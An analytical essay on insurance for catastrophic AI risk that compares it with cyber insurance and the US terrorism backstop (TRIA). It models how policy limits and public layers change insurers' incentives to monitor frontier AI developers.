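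Tech Policy Press credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard in the industry. That may overstate their role, as firms had other reasons to adopt it and some large ones still hadn't. Six breaches in 2024 each affected at least 100 million victims, and multi-factor authentication could have prevented four of them, according to Identity Theft Resource Center figures that Pain and Romanosky cite. The figures don't show whether the companies had cyber insurance.

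Insurers also have information about many firms. In March 2024, they warned policyholders about a flaw in Citrix software and told them how to fix it. An insurer that covered many businesses using the same AI model could do something similar if it knew which model they used.

After an attack, insurers supply investigators and lawyers, often at lower prices they have negotiated. This can shorten the disruption and so reduce harm. But insurers may also pay ransoms, and Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023) that these payments fund further attacks, which create demand for more insurance. They also suggest that insurers may have an interest in keeping risks high. Other scholars dispute this, and an insurer that has already sold its policies for the year loses money when attacks increase.

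### What cyber insurers failed to learn

Conditions for getting cover don't help an insurer distinguish between the firms that meet them. To reward firms for doing more than the conditions require, an insurer has to know how risky each one is. Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that cyber insurers never managed to do this.

Cyber insurers started with poor data. Companies had to report breaches of personal information but could usually keep other attacks quiet, and attackers changed their methods as defences improved. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

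Insurers also relied on long questionnaires instead of technical inspections. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Inspections would have cost money and annoyed customers, who could switch to a less demanding insurer. So, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, which gave companies little financial reason to improve their security.

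Insurers don't always collect useful data from their claims, even when their own money is at risk. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes preferred not to record which safeguards had been in place, because people suing the company might obtain the record. This reduced the cost of the lawsuit, but the insurer lost information that could have prevented other attacks.

Schwarcz has long been sceptical of regulation by insurance, but a study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen also supports his view. Ning, who describes the study in Pain and Romanosky's report, used data from one of the largest insurance brokers on US contracts between 2019 and 2022. A firm's answers to a questionnaire helped predict whether it obtained cover. Its security score, which an outside company assigned after scanning its systems, did not help predict this and had no meaningful effect on the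 premium, although such scores have proved useful in predicting attacks. Insurers mainly protected themselves by limiting how much cover they sold, particularly to large firms.

Premium discounts may be too small to persuade firms to invest in security. In an example from Pain and Romanosky, a firm would have to spend $100,000 on security to save $10,000 on a policy with a $100,000 limit. The discount alone would take ten years to cover that cost.

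Ning's results come from a single broker, and his analysis of who obtained cover uses only 2021 and 2022. Smaller insurers may also have had no access to the security scores. But he tested for moral hazard and found no evidence that firms became riskier after buying insurance. This result is equally consistent with insurers' demands roughly offsetting moral hazard and with neither having much effect.

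Pain and Romanosky take a more favourable view of the industry. Pain works for the Geneva Association, and insurers contributed several of the case studies in their report, so its success stories deserve some caution. But Pain and Romanosky concede that insurers still struggle to tell safe firms from risky ones. Nearly a third of respondents to one survey didn't know of any free risk-management services in their policies. Pain and Romanosky disagree with Schwarcz and Wolff mostly about how much good the basic conditions have done, which nobody has measured well.

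### Cyber as a market without a backstop

The cyber insurance market grew for more than two decades without a dedicated federal backstop. The US terrorism programme under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) is a partial exception. In December 2016 the Treasury confirmed in guidance that TRIA includes stand-alone cyber policies. But the programme pays only for events that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, which would exclude an accidental software failure or an ordinary ransom attack.

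Insurers have repeatedly asked for something broader. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended assessing whether catastrophic cyberattacks called for a federal insurance response, and the Treasury asked for public comments that September. Three years later, Schwarcz and Wolff wrote that clear government support was still lacking. They said it was unclear which cyber losses the government considered catastrophic and what it would want from insurers in return for help.

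Without that help, many insurers excluded attacks by foreign states and failures of critical infrastructure, and strictly limited how much cover they sold. Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, estimates that 40 per cent of large firms are underinsured for cyber risk, according to Digital Insurance.

Cyber insurers paid for nearly all the losses they agreed to cover, yet many still relied on questionnaires rather than close monitoring. This counts against the idea that insurers will monitor closely as long as government stays out. A backstop for cyber would therefore have had little close monitoring to displace.

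However, the cyber insurance market doesn't show how insurers behave when a catastrophe could ruin them, because they excluded the losses that might have done so. Trout's prediction that insurers facing that risk would work harder beforehand therefore remains largely untested there. A backstop might have required insurers to cover losses they now exclude, and so to learn more about them. They might equally have sold more policies based on the same questionnaires.

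### Will AI insurance follow the same path?

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, base their optimism about AI on the growth of cyber insurance, which started small and is now, by their figure, a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They recommend treating different kinds of AI loss separately, so that difficulty in insuring one kind doesn't cast doubt on the others. This is sensible because a robot that injures a worker raises fairly familiar insurance questions, and insurers can cover that injury without first solving the problem of AI-assisted bioweapons.

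Schwarcz and Wolff think AI risk will be harder for insurers to handle than cyber risk. The technology changes so quickly that last year's losses may be a poor guide to next year's. Some losses will never be recorded as AI losses, because the victim of a cyberattack may not find out that the attacker used a model to write the code. Insurers that want to require safeguards will also struggle to choose them, since there is little agreement on what makes an AI system safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. AI does not yet have an equivalent of multi-factor authentication, a cheap measure that nearly everyone agrees is worth having. Accumulation risk adds to the difficulty, as it does in cyber insurance.

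They concede that many AI losses are accidents, which are easier to predict than cyber losses, usually caused by an intelligent opponent, as long as the technology doesn't change too quickly. They also expect insurers to do reasonably well with risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent.

These positions are more compatible than they seem. Abraham and Sharkey predict that firms will be able to buy AI insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff predict that this insurance won't make AI much safer, but they accept that insurers may be useful in paying claims. Abraham has argued both that new insurance markets tend to emerge and that insurers seldom act as effective regulators. Experience with cyber insurance has so far supported both claims.

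Schwarcz and Wolff would rather rely on law than on insurers for loss data. The US government waited two decades for insurers to collect information on cyberattacks before President Biden signed a law in 2022 that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report them. If AI developers had to report incidents too, a backstop that weakened insurers' record-keeping would do less damage.

AI insurance could differ most from cyber insurance in how closely insurers inspect their customers. Cyber insurers had many small customers, none of whom paid enough to justify sending in engineers. There are few frontier developers, and each could in principle pay a large premium. Trout assumes, for a rough calculation about US property and casualty insurance as a whole, that premiums average 2 to 3 per cent of the cover. At that rate, a $50 million policy would bring in $1 million to $1.5 million a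 year, which wouldn't pay for much testing of a frontier model because it also has to pay for claims. A $1 billion policy would bring in $20 million to $30 million. The true price for a frontier developer could be much higher, but an insurer would still need to sell far more cover than is common today for close inspection to make commercial sense.

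## How does a public layer change an insurer's reason to monitor?

An insurer's reason to inspect a developer depends on how much the insurer would have to pay if the developer caused a disaster. A public layer can reduce that amount and so remove the reason to inspect. It can also leave the amount unchanged, or lead the insurer to take on more risk than it otherwise would.

### When monitoring pays

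An insurer pays for monitoring when the cost is below the fall that monitoring brings in the insurer's expected retained loss. If a developer could cause losses of several sizes, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the rule is:

c < (p₁ − q₁)R₁ + (p₂ − q₂)R₂ + (p₃ − q₃)R₃ + …

Here c is the yearly cost of monitoring, p₁ is the chance of loss 1 in a given year without monitoring, and q₁ is its chance with monitoring. R₁ is the insurer's retention on loss 1. The terms for the other losses are defined the same way. The rule includes only the part of each loss that the insurer retains, not the full loss.

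Each year, a hypothetical developer has a 4 per cent chance of causing $50 million of damage, a 0.5 per cent chance of causing $1 billion and a 0.05 per cent chance of causing $20 billion, and otherwise causes none. Monitoring costs $3 million a year and halves each of these probabilities. Without monitoring, the expected damage is $2 million + $5 million + $10 million, or $17 million a year. Monitoring therefore saves society $8.5 million a year in expected damage.

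Monitoring saves the insurer much less. With a policy limit of $50 million, the insurer pays $50 million whichever loss occurs, and the chance that one of them occurs is 4.55 per cent. Its expected payment is therefore $2.275 million. Halving the probabilities saves it about $1.14 million, so it won't spend $3 million on monitoring. With a limit of $1 billion, its expected payment is $2 million + $5 million + $0.5 million, or $7.5 million. Monitoring then saves it $3.75 million, which is more than the $3 million cost.

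Suppose the state then reimburses, free of charge, 80 per cent of the insurer's payments above $100 million. On a $1 billion payment, the insurer bears the first $100 million and a fifth of the remaining $900 million, or $280 million in total. Its expected retained loss falls to $2 million + $1.4 million + $0.14 million, or $3.54 million. Monitoring would save it only $1.77 million, so it stops monitoring, even though monitoring would benefit society as much as before.

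The insurer would keep monitoring if the public layer started above $1 billion, because it would still bear all losses up to its own limit. It would also keep monitoring if the state charged a fair fee that was lower when it monitored. Without monitoring, the state has a 0.55 per cent chance each year of paying $720 million, so a fair fee is $3.96 million a year. With monitoring, the fair fee is $1.98 million. Monitoring would therefore save the insurer $1.98 million in fees and $1.77 million in claims, again a total of $3.75 million a year.

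| Arrangement | Insurer bears of a $50 million loss | Insurer bears of a $1 billion loss | Insurer bears of a $20 billion loss | Insurer's yearly saving from monitoring | Worth $3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million limit, no public layer | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | $1.14 million | No |
| $1 billion limit, no public layer | $50 million | $1 billion | $1 billion | $3.75 million | Yes |
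| $1 billion limit, free public layer above $100 million | $50 million | $280 million | $280 million | $1.77 million | No |
| $1 billion limit, public layer above $1 billion | $50 million | $1 billion | $1 billion | $3.75 million | Yes |
| $1 billion limit, public layer above $100 million for a fair fee that falls with monitoring | $50 million | $280 million | $280 million | $3.75 million, including the lower fee | Yes |

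Charging for the public layer gives an insurer more reason to monitor only if the fee is lower for insurers that do. An insurer that pays $3.96 million whether or not it monitors still saves only $1.77 million by monitoring. According to Trout, the US terrorism and nuclear schemes both charge essentially flat rates. To reward monitoring through the fee, the state would have to judge the quality of the monitoring, which is the kind of judgement governments hope to leave to insurers.

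Private reinsurance on the same terms would reduce the insurer's retention by the same amount, but the reinsurer would save $1.98 million a year if developers were monitored. Together, the two companies would save $3.75 million, so they could share the $3 million cost of monitoring and both come out ahead. If the state replaced the reinsurer, it would stand to save the same $1.98 million, but its officials' pay would not depend on saving it.

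### How a low limit weakens monitoring

The first row of the table assumes no government involvement. On these numbers, the policy limit has to reach about $727 million before monitoring saves the insurer more than it costs. With a $300 million limit, the size of OpenAI's reported cover, monitoring would save the insurer just over $1.8 million. The true costs and probabilities for a frontier developer could be very different, but a low limit alone can remove the insurer's reason to monitor.

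Some evidence suggests that insurers put more effort into policies with larger limits. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. This is anecdotal, and the attention may be careful pricing rather than inspection. Studies of pollution insurance that he cites suggest a similar pattern. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have made firms more careless, while cover for catastrophes such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made them safer.

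A limit also affects which dangers an insurer looks for. A test that halves only the chance of the $20 billion loss would save society $5 million a year, but it would save an insurer with a $1 billion limit just $250,000. A test that halves only the chance of the $50 million loss would save both society and the insurer $1 million a year. The insurer would choose the second test, even though the first saves society five times as much. It would also gain nothing from a safeguard that reduced a $20 billion loss to $1 billion.

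A public layer that starts above the policy limit protects the insurer's incentive better than the developer's. A developer rich enough to pay for damage above the limit has a reason to prevent it. In the example with a $1 billion limit, the developer bears $19 billion of the largest loss, and monitoring reduces its expected cost by $4.75 million a year, so it has a good reason to pay for safety work itself. If the state promises to pay that $19 billion to the developer's victims and doesn't recover the money from the developer, the developer loses that reason, while the insurer's reason to monitor is unchanged.

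The effect of a backstop on monitoring also depends on how much cover insurers would have sold without it. If they would have sold the developer a $1 billion policy anyway, the free public layer above $100 million cuts what they save by monitoring from $3.75 million to $1.77 million. Monitoring costs $3 million, so they stop. If they would have sold only a $50 million policy, and the backstop persuades them to sell the $1 billion one, their saving rises from $1.14 million to $1.77 million. That is still too little to justify $3 million of monitoring, but it is enough to justify a simpler inspection costing $1.5 million, which would not have been worthwhile without the backstop.

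### Why a layer above the limit might bring insurers in

Trout and colleagues argue that a layer of government cover above the private layers would give insurers the confidence to enter the market and bear more of the risk. They think government cover did this for nuclear power. They also expect it to guard against insurers suddenly withdrawing cover for AI catastrophes.

It is hard to see how a public layer would give an insurer this confidence on a single policy. An insurer with a $1 billion limit pays at most $1 billion, whoever pays for the damage above that. If the layer makes the insurer bolder, it must do so through the insurer's other policies or the supply of reinsurance.

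Suppose an insurer can afford to lose $1 billion in one event and wants to cover five developers like the one in the example. A new way of defeating their safeguards might work on all five at once, so the insurer limits each policy to $200 million. At that limit, monitoring saves it $1.55 million per developer, which is less than monitoring costs. If the state agrees to pay whatever the insurer owes above $1 billion for any one event, the insurer can raise each limit to $1 billion, and an accident at a single developer will cost it the full amount. If nearly all accidents affect one developer at a time, monitoring will then save it close to $3.75 million per developer, and it will start to inspect them all.

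The backstop crowds in only some kinds of monitoring. A weakness that all five developers share would cost the insurer $1 billion with or without the backstop, so the insurer has no new reason to look for one. But with the backstop, the cover at stake grows from $1 billion to $5 billion, and the state would pay the other $4 billion.

Insurers also limit the cover they sell when they can't buy reinsurance. *A Role for Government?* (Anne Gron and Alan Sykes, Regulation magazine, 2002) explains why reinsurance can disappear after a disaster. A large, unexpected loss uses up insurers' capital, and new capital is expensive because investors can't easily tell an insurer with profitable plans from one that needs their money for old claims. Insurers that are short of capital avoid risk, so they charge much more for cover that could produce many claims at once, or stop selling it. The high prices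 then rebuild their capital and attract new competitors, and the shortage passes.

Gron and Sykes point out that the shortage of liability insurance in the 1980s lasted much longer than the shortage of catastrophe reinsurance in the early 1990s. This fits their theory, since liability claims can arrive years after the policy ends and insurers can't be sure how much capital they have left. A shortage after an AI disaster could also last a long time if the lawsuits took years.

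A public layer could replace the missing reinsurance in the meantime, so that primary insurers kept selling large policies and inspecting the firms that bought them. If it started above the reinsurers' own layer and capped their total loss from one event, it could also bring reinsurers back sooner.

However, the fear of ruin that keeps insurers away from large risks also makes them careful with the large risks they do accept. Trout expects insurers to work hardest on the catastrophes they cover, but also finds that they typically leave the market when a catastrophic risk is new. The rule above includes only expected losses, so it understates an insurer's reason to monitor when a $1 billion claim would bankrupt it. By reducing the fear of ruin, a backstop could attract more insurers but make each one less careful.

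### When every insurer waits for the others

Insurers may stay out of a market that would work if they all entered. Rustam Ibragimov, Dwight Jaffee and Johan Walden (2009) set out the theory in *Nondiversification Traps in Catastrophe Insurance Markets*. In their model, the industry has enough capital to share the risk, but no insurer offers cover because sharing the risk among only a few insurers is worse for them than not insuring it. This can happen when possible losses are extreme and an insurer's owners can lose only what they have invested.

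A hypothetical market with ten insurers illustrates the trap. Each insurer has $300 million of capital and could sell one developer $1 billion of cover. Each developer has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a $1 billion loss, independently of the others. An insurer will enter the market only if its chance of ruin is below 0.5 per cent a year, roughly the standard set by European solvency rules.

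An insurer that enters alone has a 1 per cent chance of ruin. If two insurers enter and split every claim equally, one loss costs each of them $500 million and ruins both. Either developer could cause that loss, so the chance of ruin doubles to about 2 per cent. With three insurers, each pays $333 million, which is still enough to ruin them, and the chance is about 3 per cent. With four, each pays $250 million and survives. It would take two losses in the same year to ruin them, and the chance of that is about 0.06 per cent. The market is therefore safe enough for four or more insurers, but each of the first three to enter would take an unacceptable risk unless it was sure that others would follow.

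A state scheme could break this deadlock by reinsuring the early entrants until enough others had joined, or by making all ten join a pool from the start. The state might never have to pay anything. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden also see a possible role for a central agency that coordinates insurers. A backstop that worked this way wouldn't displace private cover, since there would have been none without it.

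Coordination would help much less if AI losses happened at the same time. If one flaw caused a $1 billion loss at all ten developers, each insurer in the pool would owe $1 billion and all of them would fail. Sharing losses among the ten would not help, and the scheme would need public money. The present shortage of cover for frontier developers could also arise either because insurers are failing to coordinate or because they think nobody would pay enough to make the risk worthwhile, and it is difficult to tell which from outside.

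Insurers in a pool may also have a reason to monitor only if they share the cost. Suppose ten insurers each hold a tenth of a $1 billion policy on the developer in the earlier example. Monitoring would save each of them $375,000 a year but cost $3 million, so none would pay for it alone. Together they would save $3.75 million a year, but they would have to hire inspectors jointly. Otherwise, each would wait for another to do it.

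### What a backstop does to skill over time

A free public layer can also weaken monitoring gradually by driving out reinsurers, which can't compete with a price of zero. Some reinsurers have skills that primary insurers lack. Munich Re, for example, tested the mortgage-screening tool it insured. If the state supplied the upper layers of cover, a reinsurer like Munich Re would have less reason to learn how to test frontier models.

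Gron and Sykes describe a case in which temporary help outlasted the need for it. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers would sell airlines only minimal cover for damage on the ground, so governments provided cover. By late 2002 some private insurers were willing to return, but the airlines complained about their prices and governments extended the public programmes. Gron and Sykes worried that subsidised public cover would crowd out private insurance and let the airlines pass the risks they created on to others. But they recognised that some emergency measure was reasonable, because the airlines couldn't legally fly without cover.

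Merely expecting a public layer may discourage insurers from building expertise. In the example with a $1 billion limit and no public layer, monitoring earns the insurer a net $750,000 a year per developer. If the insurer must first spend $15 million on a team that can test frontier models, it would need four years to recover that money with five developers as customers. If it expects the state to take over the upper layers in two years, it won't hire the team, even though each inspection would pay for itself today. A backstop could therefore reduce monitoring while Congress was still debating it. A temporary backstop might have the opposite effect if insurers believed it would end and leave them with the whole risk.

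Trout notes that insurers usually enter a new market with small or limited policies and collect data as losses come in. This is cheaper than modeling the danger beforehand, which they have to do for catastrophes. Such modeling is expensive and speculative, and a secure future market would help to finance it.

Competition makes that investment harder to recover. Trout, drawing on Abraham and Schwarcz, describes an insurer that teaches a customer to prevent accidents, then loses the customer to a rival that can charge less because the customer is now safer. The customer might also decide it no longer needs insurance. Trout cites evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses. This problem exists without a backstop, but a backstop that attracted many competing insurers could make it worse. Each insurer would then gain less from finding out what makes a model safe, although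 developers would have a wider choice of cover.

### Firms that expect a rescue

Insurers can monitor only the firms that buy their policies. If developers expect government help after a disaster, they may buy less cover or none. Raschky and Weck-Hannemann (2007), in *Charity Hazard*, describe such help as insurance without a premium.

A firm with a 0.5 per cent annual chance of a $1 billion loss would pay a fair premium of $5 million a year for full cover. If the firm expects government to pay 60 per cent of any uninsured loss, the policy spares it only the remaining $400 million, which is worth $2 million a year on average. The firm would be paying $3 million extra for certainty. In Raschky and Weck-Hannemann's model, a cautious buyer still insures fully when it expects little aid. As the expected aid rises, the buyer becomes indifferent between insuring and not insuring, and then relies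 on government. A large company that cares mainly about average costs would give up its policy sooner.

When fewer firms buy cover, some insurers may leave the market and the rest may raise their prices to meet their costs, so even fewer firms buy it. A developer that responds to higher prices by buying a smaller policy moves towards the $50 million case in the table, in which its insurer has no reason to monitor it.

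The theory of charity hazard comes from natural disasters, where aid goes to the people who would otherwise have bought the insurance. An AI developer, by contrast, wants insurance against what it may owe to others, so it gains little if government compensates the victims and then recovers the money from it. Trout points out that government can also help through emergency services that contain the damage, or through cheap loans and contracts that help an important industry recover. From a brief look at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, he thinks the companies responsible received quite limited help, although they relied on the government's emergency response. He also notes that an AI disaster might provoke a regulatory backlash instead of a bailout, and that the more likely developers think this is, the less charity hazard there will be.

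Raschky and Weck-Hannemann acknowledge that early studies of disaster aid gave mixed results, but later work suggests that the form of the aid matters. In *Uncertainty of Governmental Relief and the Crowding out of Flood Insurance* (2013), Raschky, Schwarze and colleagues compared Austria's assured partial relief with Germany's ad hoc political promises of full relief, and found that such differences significantly affect demand for private cover. *An experimental study of charity hazard* (2019) found that government compensation reduced demand for flood insurance whether it was certain or risky.

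A backstop could therefore increase demand for private insurance if it replaced a vague hope of government rescue with a promise to cover only specified losses. Suppose a statute convinces the firm in the example that government will pay only for losses above $1 billion. Its policy for the first $1 billion is then worth the full $5 million a year again. Trout argues that the US terrorism and nuclear programmes worked partly in this way, with private firms accepting more financial responsibility in return for a predictable government layer.

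For this to work, the government has to keep its promise not to pay below the attachment point. Clarke and Wren-Lewis argue in *Solving Commitment Problems in Disaster Risk Finance* that schemes which transfer risk before a disaster can help governments keep such promises, though how much they help depends on which commitment problems are most severe. Michel-Kerjan and Volkman Wise conclude from their model that a government gains in the long run by capping relief, but that a cap becomes harder to introduce the longer the government waits. If an uninsured start-up caused an $800 million accident and went bankrupt, its victims would ask why the state was refusing them help that it would have given had the damage been twice as large.

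## Did the US terrorism programme displace private insurance capital?

TRIA probably displaced some private reinsurance for very large attacks, because reinsurers can't sell coverage that the government provides free. But private insurers took on more terrorism risk as Congress reduced the federal share. Nobody knows how much private capital would have returned if Congress had done nothing in 2002.

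### How terrorism cover vanished

Before September 2001, American businesses' insurance policies usually covered terrorism by default and at no extra charge, much as many policies now cover AI losses by default. The attacks of 11 September then cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) by the Federal Insurance Office, the US Treasury office that helps to run the programme. Reinsurers reimbursed about two-thirds of that sum.

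Reinsurers were also the first to leave. Webel (2022) explains in *Terrorism Risk Insurance*, an overview for Congress's research service, that they had neither public data nor models for pricing another attack. Most withdrew within months. Primary insurers had the same problem and could no longer pass the risk on, so they tried to withdraw too. Most state regulators let them exclude terrorism from commercial policies, which already excluded war. The main exception was workers' compensation, which pays employees injured at work, because state laws do not let insurers exclude terrorism from it or limit what they pay.

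For most of 2002, businesses could hardly buy terrorism cover at any price. Some property and construction deals require it, so Congress feared that projects would stall and jobs would disappear. Webel calls the evidence of such harm largely anecdotal.

Congress passed TRIA in November 2002, 14 months after the September 11 attacks, which was perhaps too soon to tell whether the insurance shortage would pass without help. Gron and Sykes's theory of insurance shortages implies that it eventually would have, and some private insurers were willing to return to the airline market by late 2002. But without TRIA, terrorism cover for a Manhattan office tower could have taken much longer to return, and we can't know how long.

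### What TRIA promises and what it charges

TRIA requires insurers to offer terrorism cover with most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, and it reimburses them for part of what they pay out. According to the Federal Insurance Office, the terms an insurer offers for terrorism must not differ materially from the policy's terms for other losses. TRIA does not set the price, and businesses can decline the offer.

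The government pays nothing until the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism, and the Secretary cannot certify one that causes less than $5 million of insured losses. Losses from certified attacks must also exceed a "program trigger" of $200 million in the year. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of insurance TRIA covers. Above that deductible, the Treasury pays 80 per cent of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays the rest.

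Once insured losses across the industry reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles pay for losses above that amount. Insured businesses bear those losses themselves.

TRIA's attachment point depends on the insurer's size. An insurer with $1 billion of relevant premiums pays the first $200 million itself, while one with $15 billion pays the first $3 billion. Webel (2025), in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, puts insurers' combined deductibles at about $63 billion in 2024, slightly more than the insured cost of the September 2001 attacks in today's money. However, federal payments would probably begin when total losses were well below that amount, because an attack on one city would cause large losses for some insurers and none for others.

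Congress has made the programme's terms less generous since 2002, as the table shows. The last row applies them to an insurer with $1 billion of premiums that suffers a $1 billion loss.

| Term | Original programme | Programme in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | End of 2005 | End of 2027 |
| Attacks covered | Foreign terrorism | Foreign and domestic terrorism |
| Smallest attack that counts | $5 million | $5 million |
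| Program trigger | None | $200 million |
| Insurer's deductible | 7 per cent of premiums | 20 per cent of premiums |
| Federal share above the deductible | 90 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Annual cap on insured losses | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| What the example insurer keeps of its $1 billion loss | $163 million | $360 million |

Inflation has also reduced the real value of the federal commitment. Webel calculates that the $100 billion cap would be nearly $180 billion today if Congress had raised it with consumer prices.

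Insurers pay nothing in advance for the federal cover. After an attack, the Treasury recovers some of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance premiums, a process called recoupment. To set the amount, the Treasury starts with the aggregate retention amount, which in 2025 was the lower of $53.3 billion and the total insured loss. It then subtracts the losses that insurers bore themselves and must collect 140 per cent of the remainder.

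For example, suppose an attack causes $30 billion of insured losses, and the affected insurers' deductibles total $15 billion. The Treasury pays 80 per cent of the remaining $15 billion, or $12 billion, and insurers bear $18 billion. The retention amount is the full $30 billion, which is $12 billion more than insurers bear. The Treasury must collect 140 per cent of that difference, or $16.8 billion, which is $4.8 billion more than it paid.

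With losses of $90 billion and deductibles of $40 billion, the Treasury pays $40 billion and insurers bear $50 billion. The insurers' share is now only $3.3 billion below the retention amount, so the Treasury must collect $4.62 billion. It may choose to recover the rest, but the law limits the discretionary surcharge to 3 per cent. TRIA therefore works much like a compulsory loan after medium-sized attacks, but most of the money paid after the worst ones is effectively a grant.

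Recoupment does little to make an individual insurer pay for the risk it takes. The Treasury can vary the surcharge by region and type of insurance, but the surcharge still spreads the cost across insurers and customers unconnected to the attack. An insurer that doubled its cover in the most exposed part of a city would double its possible claim on the Treasury without paying anything extra beforehand, whereas a private reinsurer would want a higher premium.

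### A temporary measure that kept being renewed

Congress intended TRIA to last three years. The Act's stated purpose was to give private markets a transitional period to stabilise, resume pricing terrorism cover and build the capacity to absorb future losses.

Congress has extended the programme four times. In 2005 it introduced the trigger and reduced the government's exposure. In 2007 it added cover for domestic terrorism and sped up recoupment. The programme lapsed for 12 days at the start of 2015 before a new law revived it. That law gradually raised the trigger from $100 million to $200 million and cut the federal share from 85 to 80 per cent. The fourth extension, in 2019, left the terms essentially unchanged and moved the expiry date to the end of 2027.

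Another renewal looked likely by late 2026. The House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 on 29 June for a seven-year extension. Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026) reports that the House bill would raise the minimum qualifying loss from $5 million to $10 million in 2029 and require the Treasury to announce when it starts to consider certifying an attack. According to Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, the Senate passed its own bill without opposition on 28 September. Both bills would extend the programme until 2034, more than 30 years after it began as a three-year measure. Insurance Business' *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (2026) reports that they differ on "key thresholds", so the two chambers still had to agree on one text at the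 end of September.

Almost every organised interest supports renewing TRIA. Insurers' trade associations want it, and so does the Coalition to Insure Against Terrorism, which represents the property owners, banks, energy companies and other businesses that buy the cover (*Business Coalition Submits Comments to Treasury on TRIA Effectiveness Review*, 2026). Bankers want it because the buildings they lend against need insurance. The American Bankers Association credits TRIA with helping the economy avoid a crisis in commercial lending (ABA Banking Journal, *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged senators to approve the Senate's renewal bill (*Support for S. 4395, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act*, 2026).

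All of them benefit from free federal cover, whether or not it displaces private capital. The taxpayers who would pay for a very large attack have no comparable lobby, but the Consumer Federation of America questioned the programme in 2013 because it doubted that insurers still needed help as their capital grew. Presidents have been more sceptical than Congress. The Bush administration opposed expanding TRIA, Obama's budgets proposed scaling it back, and the first Trump administration said it was considering ways to reduce taxpayers' exposure.

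TRIA's history also casts some doubt on the idea that a temporary backstop encourages insurers to prepare for its end. An insurer would invest in replacing TRIA only if it believed Congress would let the programme expire. After four renewals it would have little reason to believe that, and the investors who might have funded a private alternative would have even less. Insurers and investors would have the same doubts about a promise to withdraw an AI backstop after a few years, especially if lenders and customers had come to rely on the cover.

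### Who would buy cover that the government gives away?

The simplest argument for crowding out, made by the Congressional Budget Office, is that private reinsurers cannot compete with free federal cover. Under the current terms, the insurer in the table passes $640 million of its $1 billion loss to the Treasury. A private reinsurer would have to charge for covering that $640 million, so the insurer is better off taking the federal cover.

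The cap also rules out private reinsurance above the federal layer. Insurers that have met their deductibles owe nothing for industry losses beyond $100 billion, so they have no liability to reinsure. Reinsurers can cover only the deductible and the insurer's 20 per cent share of losses above it.

The economists Dwight Jaffee and Thomas Russell also argued that TRIA crowds out private capital in the highest layers, where that capital would be slowest to return and most expensive. Investors might be willing to bear such losses through reinsurers or catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but are not repaid if a disaster happens. But they will not develop a product for a layer that the government already covers for free.

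This matters for monitoring as well as for taxpayers. Reinsurers had a reason to ask which buildings an insurer covered and how much of its business was in one place, because they bore losses that TRIA later took over.

The price argument is hard to fault, but it does not establish how much cover insurers would have bought without TRIA. If reinsurers would have charged so much that insurers excluded terrorism, as they did in 2002, the free federal layer displaced very little private capital.

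### What investors made of TRIA

Jeffrey Brown, David Cummins, Christopher Lewis and Ran Wei tried to measure TRIA's value in *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (2004). They identified 13 events in the run-up to TRIA's enactment and examined how share prices responded in the industries it was most likely to affect, including insurance, banking, construction and property. If investors thought TRIA would help an industry, that industry's shares should have done better than expected when the bill became more likely to pass.

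The effects were mostly negative. TRIA was at best neutral for property and casualty insurers because, according to the study, they lost the option not to offer terrorism cover. For the other industries, the study suggests that TRIA may have impeded more efficient private solutions, failed to deal with nuclear, chemical and biological attacks, or lowered investors' expectations of federal help after a future attack.

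Only the first of those explanations involves crowding out. The last implies nearly the reverse, that investors had been counting on an unlimited rescue and TRIA replaced it with a narrower promise. We can't tell from share prices which explanation is right. The method also requires knowing when investors learned each piece of news, but expectations about a bill that took a year to negotiate probably changed between the 13 events as well as during them.

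The negative results are still awkward for TRIA's supporters, because property companies and banks were supposed to be its main beneficiaries. Yet these firms later lobbied to keep it. One possible explanation is that investors in 2002 expected private cover to return anyway, but by the time TRIA came up for renewal, businesses had grown used to it and had no alternative ready.

### Did insurers concentrate their risks?

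Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2011), in *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance*, looked for a change in insurers' behaviour. The study covers only the United States and compares terrorism cover, which the federal government reinsures, with ordinary property cover, which it does not. Some later papers on AI insurance wrongly cite the study as a comparison between countries, perhaps because its abstract begins by saying that nine OECD countries have national terrorism programmes.

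The study uses data on individual policies held by hundreds of commercial firms. It finds that insurers spread their risk much less widely in their terrorism business than in their property business, and that concerns about having enough ready cash had less influence on how much terrorism cover they supplied.

TRIA could have this effect because it reduces the extra loss an insurer risks by concentrating its cover in one place. An insurer with $500 million of premiums has a deductible of $100 million. If it sells $1 billion of terrorism cover, divided equally between ten cities, an attack that destroys everything it insures in one of them costs it $100 million. If all the cover is in one city, the same attack costs it $1 billion without TRIA but only $280 million with it. TRIA therefore cuts the extra cost of concentration from $900 million to $180 million.

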